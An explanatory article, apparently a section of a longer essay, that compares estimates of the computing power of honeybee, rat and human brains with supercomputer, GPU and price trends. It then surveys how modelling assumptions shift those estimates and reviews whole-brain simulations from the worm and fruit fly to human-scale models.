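| Brain | Fastest supercomputer (64-bit) | Single chip (32-bit or 16-bit) | $1,000 of hardware |
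|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee, 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 1989 (1981 to 1997) | 2001 | By 2010 |
| Rat, 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 1999 (1992 to 2007) | 2011 | 2012, with a gaming card |
| Human, 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2011 (2003 to 2020) | 2024, Nvidia B200 | 2030, if prices keep falling |

Most of these dates come from trends, so they could be off by a few years. The supercomputer dates assume steady growth between two machines. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and 1.74 × 10¹⁸ for the American El Capitan in 2024, which works out to a tenfold increase every 4.3 years. The central estimate for the human brain is about 50 times the Earth Simulator's speed, and the trend reaches that a little over seven years later, in 2011. China's Tianhe-1A reached 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in late 2010, so the trend is close for the human brain. The bee and rat dates come from extending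 the same trend back from 2004.

Nvidia's V100 chip, from 2017, does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak chip speeds have grown about threefold every two years. Extrapolating back from the V100 at that rate gives 2011 as the year chips reached the level of a rat and 2001 as the year they reached that of a honeybee. The date for the human level is based on Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024 and does a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

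These speeds are for different kinds of arithmetic. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits, while makers of AI chips usually quote speeds for 16-bit numbers, which carry about three. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can handle many more of them each second. The mechanistic method doesn't require 64-bit numbers, and Bostrom's estimate allowed only five bits per spike. Some of the supercomputer dates would have been earlier if the rankings had used 16-bit speeds.

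A tenfold error in a brain estimate moves the date when computers reached that level by about four years. The human estimates span a factor of 10,000, so their supercomputer dates range from 2003 to 2020. When Carlsmith's report came out in 2020, the world's fastest supercomputer was Japan's Fugaku, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or twice the high estimate for a human brain.

Clusters built for AI are faster still, although the figures here are all theoretical peaks. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Google cluster of 50,944 chips that had a peak of over 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 2023. xAI's Colossus, built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, enough for 50,000 human brains on the central estimate and 500 on the high one. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which corresponds to half a human brain, 300 rats or 77,000 honeybees.

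Moravec thought that machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and that figure has remained a common yardstick. A post on hardware prices (Grace, 2015) estimated that computing cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s and that the price was falling tenfold roughly every four years. At that price, $1,000 bought 3.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s in 2015, equal to 25 bee brains or a tenth of a rat brain. On this trend, $1,000 buys the computing power of a bee brain in about 2010, a rat brain in 2019 and a human brain in 2030. The V100 was close to the trend. It cost $10,000 in 2020 and offered 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, less than twice what the trend predicts.

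Gaming hardware was much cheaper than this. AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a graphics card that cost $549 in January 2012, did 3.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. A home computer could therefore match the rat estimate seven years earlier than Grace's trend implies. The bee date of 2010 is probably several years too late for the same reason.

### If the test is memory

Suppose that a program stores one number for each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 32-bit numbers for this purpose, which take four bytes each. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the successor to the B200, has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the three brains compare with it as follows:

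| | Honeybee | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at four bytes per synapse | 4 gigabytes | 1.8 terabytes | 1,200 terabytes |
| Blackwell Ultra chips needed for the memory | 1 | 7 | About 4,200 |
| Blackwell Ultra chips needed for the speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Storing each synapse in one byte would cut the human requirement to about 1,000 chips and the rat's to two. But a simulation may need more than four bytes per synapse. Real synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use, and modelling this takes extra numbers for each one. The program also has to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Telling 10¹¹ neurons apart takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, so the wiring of a human brain could take up more memory than the synaptic weights. Many artificial neural networks don't need to store their wiring separately because they connect every unit in one layer to every unit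 in the next, so a weight's position in memory shows which two units it joins.

Supercomputers are also short of memory relative to their speed. El Capitan is fast enough for about 870 human brains on the central estimate, but its 5,400 terabytes of memory would hold only four or five of them at four bytes per synapse.

Computers that imitate the layout of a brain also tend to be short of synapses. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons, as many as a honeybee, but only 256 million synapses, about a quarter of the bee's. In 2024 Intel described Hala Point, a much larger system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It has 1.15 billion neurons, nearly six times as many as a rat, but only 128 billion synapses, less than a third of the rat's. Whether Hala Point has reached the level of a rat therefore depends on whether you count neurons or synapses.

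The speed at which data moves is another limit. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak chip speed grew threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, grew only 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips only 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates would multiply peak chip speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and link capacity by 29. A program limited by the links between chips would therefore have gained very little from most of the increase in peak chip speed.

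How much this matters depends on how often the program updates its synapses. Many simulations update all of them at every time step, typically every tenth of a millisecond. A computer doing that in real time for 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at four bytes each, would have to read 1.2 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. A V100 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so the job would take 12 million of them, although 20 can do arithmetic fast enough for the central estimate. Even a honeybee brain simulated this way would need 40 V100s.

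An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, as the mechanistic formula assumes. At 0.3 spikes per second, the human brain would need 3.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes per second, or 360 V100s, and the bee brain would need about a thousandth of a V100. The saving may be smaller in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that few GPU simulation programs work this way, and that tracking the events can use up much of the gain when a large, densely connected network is very active. They conclude that emulating a human brain would take a large cluster, even though a single chip now matches the central estimate for speed.

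A program that did the brain's work in some other way might need much less memory, because it wouldn't have to represent every synapse. It would still have to store knowledge and skills, and nobody knows how many bytes a person's would take up in the most compact form.

### Power and price

If the human brain performs the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. Jesse, another LessWrong user, gives Fugaku's speed as 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and its power draw as 30 megawatts, which is 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. On these figures, the brain is nearly 7,000 times as efficient, and a computer as efficient as Fugaku would need about 130 kilowatts to match the brain's speed.

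AI chips are much more energy-efficient than Fugaku. A reader of Jesse's post quoted the data sheet of Nvidia's A100 chip, which lists 6.24 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 250 watts. At that efficiency, 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 800 watts, or 40 times the brain's power. The A100 reaches this speed only on networks where half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them, so 1,600 watts is a fairer figure for most programs. Part of the improvement over Fugaku comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

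Jesse argues that the brain's advantage disappears if you count the sunlight it takes to grow a person's food, because crops and digestion waste so much of it. One reader called this "basically cheating", which is fair if the question is how efficiently the brain computes, since the losses happen before any energy reaches it. An employer choosing between a person and a machine would care more about the electricity bill. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running the A100s would cost 8 to 16 cents an hour, and even Fugaku's 130 kilowatts would cost only $13 an hour.

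The hardware costs more than the electricity. Grace estimated in 2015 that an hour's use of one FLOP/s cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars. At that price, on the central estimates, matching a bee's brain cost about a tenth of a cent an hour, a rat's 34 cents and a human's $200. With Moravec's lower estimate for the human brain, which Grace converted to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, matching a human brain cost $3 an hour. Emulation would have cost far more, between $100,000 and a trillion dollars an hour at the three levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop had found most plausible.

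By 2020, hardware matching the central estimate for a human brain cost about as much per hour as an ordinary worker's wage. Twenty V100s cost about $200,000, or roughly $8 an hour over three years of continuous use. Supercomputers cost more because of their 64-bit arithmetic. A large one typically costs about $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price, a machine as fast as El Capitan would cost about $690,000 per human brain, or $26 an hour over three years. These figures exclude staff and buildings, and they apply only if the program fits in the chips' memory. With the high estimate for the brain, each cost per brain would be 100 times larger.

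Wages are also why Grace thought a $1,000 threshold was too strict. A $1,000 machine that lasted a few years and worked only 40 hours a week would cost about 16 cents an hour, several hundred times less than it could earn. A machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million. On Grace's price trend, a computer fast enough to match the central estimate for the human brain cost $1 million in about 2018 and will cost $1,000 in about 2030.

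## Which assumptions change the answer most?

The central estimate for the human brain, about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is the sum of two nearly equal parts, one for synapses and one for firing decisions. Lowering a single factor can do little more than halve the total, because the other part stays the same, but raising one can increase it by any amount. If neurons fire ten times as often as the central estimate assumes, the total rises to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but if they fire a tenth as often, it falls only to 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

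### How often neurons fire

Earlier estimates that multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate differ mostly because they use different values for each. In 1989, Merkle assumed about 10 spikes per second. Using Bostrom's rate of 100 would raise the central estimate to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Some neurons can fire that fast, but Carlsmith thinks the average is between 0.1 and 1 spike per second.

The main limit on how often neurons fire is the energy they use to pump charged particles back across their membranes after each spike. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average about 0.16 spikes per second. Choosing every parameter to understate the energy used per spike raised the estimate only to 0.94. At an average of 13 spikes per second, the brain would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

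Experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use higher rates, between 1 and 10 spikes per second. This may be partly because researchers often find neurons to record by detecting their spikes, and so overlook the quiet ones. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may rarely fire. The average could still be 10 spikes per second, but only if Lennie's estimate is 10 to 100 times too low.

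The brain's energy supply may also rule out some combinations of synapse count and firing rate. Carlsmith suggests that a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron might not have enough energy for a high firing rate. If so, multiplying the top of one range by the top of the other could give an estimate for a brain that can't exist.

### What one spike costs

Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse gives a total between 1.1 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Numerical precision is unlikely to add much. Koch thought that quantities such as a neuron's voltage carry only 6 or 7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

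Real synapses are also unreliable, and a spike often releases no transmitter. A program can imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number, unless the brain controls the randomness in some complicated way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that whether it does was an open question. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike in 2005, but that was to cover interactions between inputs inside the receiving neuron.

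### One neuron as a small network

The simplest neuron models add up all inputs at the cell body. Real dendrites have their own ion channels, which can produce local spikes, and inputs that arrive together on one branch can affect each other. Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that dendrites in living animals spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (first posted in 2019, published in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure how complicated a neuron is. They fed random spikes through 1,278 input channels into a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from layer 5 of the cortex. They recorded whether the model fired in each millisecond, along with the voltage at its cell body, and then trained artificial networks to predict both.

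A network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate the model cell when the cell had two common types of receptor. Adding NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage as well as on the transmitter, raised the requirement to seven layers of 128 units. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gives five to eight layers, and *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, gives 600 to 900 artificial neurons. The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

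The nine hundred artificial neurons have millions of connections. The 128 units in the first layer each combine 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds, which takes 5.7 million multiplications in total. The other six layers add 3.4 million. Counting additions as well, Carlsmith gets about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells, or 2 × 10¹⁰ for each cell. The total is a million times the central estimate.

A better-designed model of the same simulated cell cut the estimate by three orders of magnitude. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that matched the cell with 8,104 parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. The earlier network has no memory, so it must reprocess recent inputs at every step. The newer model keeps about twenty slowly fading values and updates them each millisecond. It also adds up the inputs on each branch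 before combining the branches. At two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, it needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the brain.

The detailed model of the cell takes more computation than either network. Beniaguev's group reported in 2019 that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the model it imitated, so scaling up the original model in the same way would give something like 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the brain. Estimates based on the same simulated neuron can therefore be 10¹⁸, 10²¹ or 10²⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how someone reproduces it.

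Even the least computationally demanding of these may use more computation than the brain's tasks require. As Carlsmith points out, needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do everything the supercomputer can. Beniaguev's group proposed testing this more directly by teaching a real cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. ELSC also leaves open how much of the cell's potential the brain uses.

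These results still don't justify treating a neuron as a simple summing unit. Spieler and colleagues fitted a standard model that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold, and it ranked the milliseconds correctly only 91% of the time. Their own model needed at least about ten memory values, and it did much worse without a step that lets inputs interact.

Dario Amodei, then advising Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites might still add little computing because their branching shape limits how inputs can interact. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one final operation needs 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own operation, raises this only to 1,120. But this comparison assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. If it processes only the spikes that arrive, perhaps one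 per millisecond, the calculations for a hundred branches could easily require more FLOP than all the others combined.

Some evidence also suggests that complicated units are worth having. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) varied the number of units in a network and the complexity of each one. For a fixed number of parameters, units of medium complexity did best at both adding spoken digits and predicting text. Quadrupling the budget in the text task changed the best design from 512 units with 15 memory values each to 1,024 units with 25 each. Computation inside neurons could have evolved for a similar reason, but this doesn't tell us how much computation the brain does in total.

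### Updating synapses between spikes

A program that updates every synapse each millisecond does 1,000 updates per synapse per second, compared with 0.3 in the central estimate. At 10 FLOP per update, this raises the human total to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

This is partly a programming choice. If the effect of a spike fades at a known rate, the program can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate the synapse's current state. It has to do more only if the synapse changes less predictably in between. The direct electrical links between some neurons are harder to treat this way because they pass signals continuously. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, said that a model can update them at every time step. Carlsmith estimates that these links would then dominate the computation unless chemical synapses outnumbered them by about a thousand to one.

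The same choice can reduce the compute needed for firing decisions. Sarpeshkar appears to count them only when a neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOP each. At 0.3 spikes per second, that is 360 FLOP/s per neuron instead of 10,000, and the total for the brain falls to about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

### Learning, chemical signals and glia

Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method. His best guess of 1 to 100 extra FLOP per spike would raise the central total to at most 1.1 × 10¹⁶. One classic kind of learning rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side, takes about 3 to 5 FLOP per update. In 2016, Benna and Fusi proposed a more elaborate synapse model, with several variables that change at different speeds so that new learning doesn't immediately overwrite old memories. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that this could take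 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one variable.

Growing new connections probably adds little to the computing power needed to match a brain, because it happens slowly. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a higher estimate because the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

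Chemical signals that spread through brain tissue can change how whole circuits behave, but a program could represent such a signal with one value for a whole group of neurons. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, thought these signals could be very important without adding much computation.

Glia may also contribute to the brain's computation. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes keep track of the animal's failed actions and then trigger a change in behaviour. One human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses. But Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

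### Are insect neurons like ours?

The honeybee estimate of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s uses human values for the firing rate, the computation per spike and the computation per firing decision. The first two may not suit insects. Some invertebrate neurons release transmitter continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage, so counting spikes would miss part of what they do. If a program had to update all of a bee's synapses every millisecond, it would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, nearly 800 times the central estimate. Raising the firing rate to 10 spikes per second would have a smaller effect, increasing the estimate to about 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

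The amount of computation assumed per firing decision matters more for the bee, because firing decisions make up three quarters of its total. In a well-studied neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, researchers think the dendrites and cell body carry out logarithms, multiplication and addition. Carlsmith notes that a computer could do that arithmetic directly, without modelling the cell. In crabs and related animals, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that move the stomach. Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well, though simpler programs might too. Using a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron would raise the bee estimate to 10¹² FLOP/s.

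Neurons may differ even among mammals. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares how well networks of the same size imitate human and rat neurons. The networks were less accurate for the human cells, which have larger dendrites and respond more sharply to NMDA receptors. This suggests that using the same figure for both species overstates the computing power needed to match a rat brain relative to a human one. But the test measured accuracy, which doesn't convert into FLOP/s, and it gives no direct evidence about insects.

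### Byrnes and Cannell on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of an RTX 4090 gaming GPU, is a very conservative upper bound on what AGI would need to run. He starts from Carlsmith's estimate of how many spikes cross synapses each second and narrows it to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. The central estimate also comes to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if we choose the options that need the least computation for synapses and neurons. One FLOP per spike requires 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and treating neurons as simple summing units adds 10¹³.

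Byrnes's claim is about a program that does the brain's job in its own way. It would be hard to defend as an upper bound on the computing power needed to simulate the brain. In some models, for example, the brain represents a thing by activating a random set of neurons from a large pool, but a program could use a serial number instead. Neurons in the cortex also form closely connected groups of about 100, called minicolumns. Byrnes guesses that a programmer could write code that does what a whole minicolumn does without simulating each neuron.

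Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Byrnes estimates that running GPT-3 twice takes about a tenth of the FLOP that the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds, and achieves something vaguely comparable. If so, the brain doesn't achieve an unusual amount with each operation. The argument depends on how much of the language areas' work GPT-3 really does, which nobody has measured.

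Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, agrees that 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second is a good middle estimate, but argues that a GPU can't process them at its advertised speed. GPUs reach that speed by multiplying large, full grids of numbers, whereas most pairs of neurons in the brain have no synapse between them. Cannell estimates that fitting the brain's connections into full grids would take at least 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zeros. Running through them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

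Skipping the zeros reduces the arithmetic, but the GPU must still fetch about one byte from memory for each operation. That comes to 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 can read only about 10¹², so about 100 of them would be needed. A synapse avoids this problem because it stores its weight where it uses it. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that moving all of a brain's weights the three centimetres from a GPU's memory to its processor 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

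Memory is also limited. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that holding a brain-sized circuit takes about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. The objection therefore matters a lot to someone who wants one artificial brain on a home computer, but less to a company that wants thousands. The copies would have to share their weights, though, so they couldn't each learn different things without more memory. Byrnes isn't worried about energy, since a machine using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would still cost only about $2 an hour to run.

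Byrnes and Cannell agree on the number of spikes but disagree about whether AGI will need a large, sparse circuit like the brain's, so better measurements of firing rates wouldn't settle their argument. Cannell thinks the brain's circuit is large because this lets it use only a few of its many weights at each step, which reduces the computation needed. Byrnes thinks many of the synapses are redundant and that good software could do without them.

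### Dettmers's case for 10²¹ FLOP/s

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, estimated that the brain does about 10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He was responding to Kurzweil, who had multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and a firing rate of about 200 spikes per second. Dettmers thought this method ignored most of what happens inside a neuron. By 2013 researchers had attached tiny clamps to dendrites and shown that the spikes there helped to process information.

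Dettmers compared a neuron with a convolutional network, the type of program then most successful at recognising images. A spike in one dendrite amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches, which Dettmers likened to a step in these networks that keeps only the largest of several nearby values. Dettmers placed most of the computation in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains about three quarters of the brain's neurons and whose Purkinje cells have about 100,000 synapses each. Dettmers regarded the total as a lower bound because it left out proteins and changes in gene activity.

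Dettmers gives the adult brain 86 billion neurons and about 10 trillion synapses, but also says that the average neuron has at least 5,000 synapses, which would make at least 430 trillion. Dettmers's total for the brain's computing power is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's argument about the brain's energy use, which implies a limit of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The total is more than 50 times that.

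Dettmers was right that dendrites do more than pass signals along, and later work on NMDA receptors supports that. How much computation this takes is much less certain. The 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s implied by Beniaguev's network is weak support for Dettmers's estimate, because both figures come from treating a neuron as a convolutional network. Spieler's much smaller model showed that this can take far more computation than necessary.

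### How far each assumption moves the date

Neuroscientists could settle some of these disagreements by finding out how often neurons fire, whether dendritic computation affects behaviour and how insect synapses work. Other disagreements arise because the estimates are of different quantities. Byrnes estimates what the best program would need, Cannell what a brain-like circuit would need on a GPU, and Dettmers how much processing the brain itself does. A brain could do the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP/s by Dettmers's measure even if a well-written program could do the same job with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

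The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The dates assume that supercomputers become ten times faster every 4.3 years, as they did between 2004 and 2024.

| Changed assumption | Human total (FLOP/s) | Change in orders of magnitude: human | Change in orders of magnitude: honeybee | Shift in human date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron needs Beniaguev's network | 2 × 10²¹ | +6.0 | +6.2 | 26 years later |
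| Every synapse updates each millisecond | 3 × 10¹⁸ | +3.2 | +2.9 | 14 years later |
| Each neuron needs Spieler's 8,104-parameter model | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | +2.9 | +3.1 | 13 years later |
| Each neuron needs a Hodgkin-Huxley model | 10¹⁷ | +1.7 | +1.9 | 7 years later |
| Neurons fire 10 times per second | 3 × 10¹⁶ | +1.2 | +0.9 | 5 years later |
| Learning adds 100 FLOP per spike | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | +0.8 | +0.5 | 3 years later |
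| Each spike at a synapse costs 100 FLOP | 10¹⁶ | +0.7 | +0.5 | 3 years later |
| Neurons fire once per second | 4 × 10¹⁵ | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1 year later |
| Neurons are simple summing units | 9 × 10¹⁴ | −0.3 | −0.6 | 1 year earlier |
| Each spike at a synapse costs 1 FLOP | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1 year earlier |
| Each glial cell costs as much as a neuron | 3 × 10¹⁵ | +0.2 | 0.0 | 1 year later |

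Modeling every neuron with Beniaguev's network would move the date when supercomputers match a human brain from 2011 to 2037. Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would put it around 2006, and Cannell's estimate of 10¹⁷ for a brain-like circuit on GPUs would put it around 2018. The 2037 date also depends on the hardware trend continuing. *Brain Efficiency* argues that the GPUs of 2021 were already within one or two orders of magnitude of the practical limits on their energy efficiency. If so, further gains in speed will increasingly have to come from more chips and more power.

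## What happened when whole brains were simulated?

Supercomputers passed the central estimates of the computing power of rat and human brains more than a decade ago. Researchers have since run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them can do what a human or even a rat can. The simulations that come closest to real behaviour are of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, two animals whose wiring biologists have mapped.

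### The worm and the fly

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses. Simulating them would take about 3 million FLOP/s, according to the formula used for the other brains. The fastest computers reached that speed in the 1960s, and home computers reached it in the 1990s. The formula fits the worm badly because some of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, an ordinary laptop would be fast enough.

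OpenWorm, which began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, biologists had measured only a small subset of those channels, so the project had to estimate the rest from other species, and the simulated nervous system could drive the body but got no sensory feedback from it. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find its way by smell or temperature.

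In 2024 Zhao and colleagues added the missing feedback in a model called BAAIWorm. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, and its body moves in real time. But the group checked only five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. The wiring diagram doesn't include the properties of the connections, so they had a computer search for values that reproduced activity recorded in real worms.

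Simeon and colleagues left out most of the biology and trained artificial networks to predict the worm's neural activity. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Judging by how the errors shrank as the group added data, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly has far more neurons, but its simulation is in some ways more impressive. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole adult brain from the map of 139,255 neurons that Dorkenwald's group published. The model uses the same simple leak-and-threshold equation for every neuron and ignores the neurons' shapes and most of their chemistry. Even so, when Shiu's group activated the sensory neurons for a taste or a touch, the model could predict which other neurons would respond, and identified pathways that real flies use for feeding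 and grooming. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system separately, and their predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments.

By the same formula, the fly needs about 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. One GPU can simulate a nervous system of this size, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a version for Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed to work with spikes. Shiu's results are some of the best evidence that simple neuron models can be good enough, at least in insects. But they cover only a few behaviours, and a model with fixed synapses can't show how a fly learns.

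There seems to be no comparable model of a honeybee. In 2012, the universities of Sheffield and Sussex began the Green Brain Project to model the bee's vision and sense of smell and use the models to control a flying robot. That is a much narrower goal than simulating all of the bee's million neurons. Without a map of the bee's wiring, researchers would have to guess most of the connections in a whole-brain model.

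### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected his brain model to a virtual body. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released a video of the fly walking, grooming and feeding next to a flickering picture of its brain. The company described the model as a complete brain emulation with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

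The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system works. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then reads a few hand-picked neurons of the kind that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. It translates their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". The body, an existing model called NeuroMechFly, carries out these instructions using controllers that could already walk and groom. Eon didn't simulate any of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn such commands into leg movements in a real fly.

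The brain model therefore only chooses from a short list of ready-made behaviours. Three rules could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The demonstration can't show whether the activity in the brain model resembles the activity in a real fly's brain.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest than the announcement. In it, the team called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credited the other groups whose models it had combined. The company also acknowledged that the visual system activity featured prominently in the video had little effect on what the fly did. Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of uploading. But if using some real wiring makes a model a partial upload, Shiu's 2024 model already was one.

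Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that making a virtual body walk proves little about the brain simulation connected to it. They connected a simulation of the *worm's* nervous system to a virtual fly and used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the fly walk. The training adjusted an artificial network that translated signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly learned to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another researcher, Benjamin Cowley, who suggests that anyone making such a model should also try it with random wiring. Shiu told the magazine that Eon's fly is not a full copy and that "embodied model" might be a better name for it.

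The field has no agreed test for success, as Carboncopies complains in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. One partial test, ZAPBench, covers zebrafish larvae. A model is given 10 seconds of recorded brain activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. Other researchers have proposed judging a virtual animal by whether its behaviour in new situations can be told apart from a real animal's, but nobody has turned this into a full benchmark.

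### Simulations from rat scale to human scale

For mammals, nobody has a complete wiring diagram, so modellers generate most of the connections from statistics. These are the main large simulations:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat-scale cortex, IBM, 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | Blue Gene/L, 32,768 processors | 9, if neurons average one spike per second |
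| Cat-scale cortex, IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | Hundreds |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

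IBM's 2007 machine could do about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 30 times the central estimate for a whole rat brain, but it couldn't run a model of the cortex alone in real time. Each neuron in the model was a single point with no branches. The synapses could change with activity, but their layout was statistical, so nothing in the model came from what any rat had learned. The model had 442 billion synapses, which is close to the usual figure for the whole rat brain and suggests that this figure may really be a count for the cortex.

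When IBM announced the cat-scale run in November 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote to the company's chief technology officer and called the claim a hoax. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building much more detailed models. He objected that IBM's neurons had no branches and no realistic ion channels, and that anyone with a large enough computer could make a billion points interact. He considered the simulation less complex than an ant's brain.

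He was right that this was not a cat's brain, or even a cat's cortex. But in its technical paper, IBM claimed to have exceeded the *scale* of a cat's cortex, and the simulation was a real advance as a test of how large a network a supercomputer could run. Markram's group used its computing power for detail instead. In 2015 it published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in IBM's rat-scale model.

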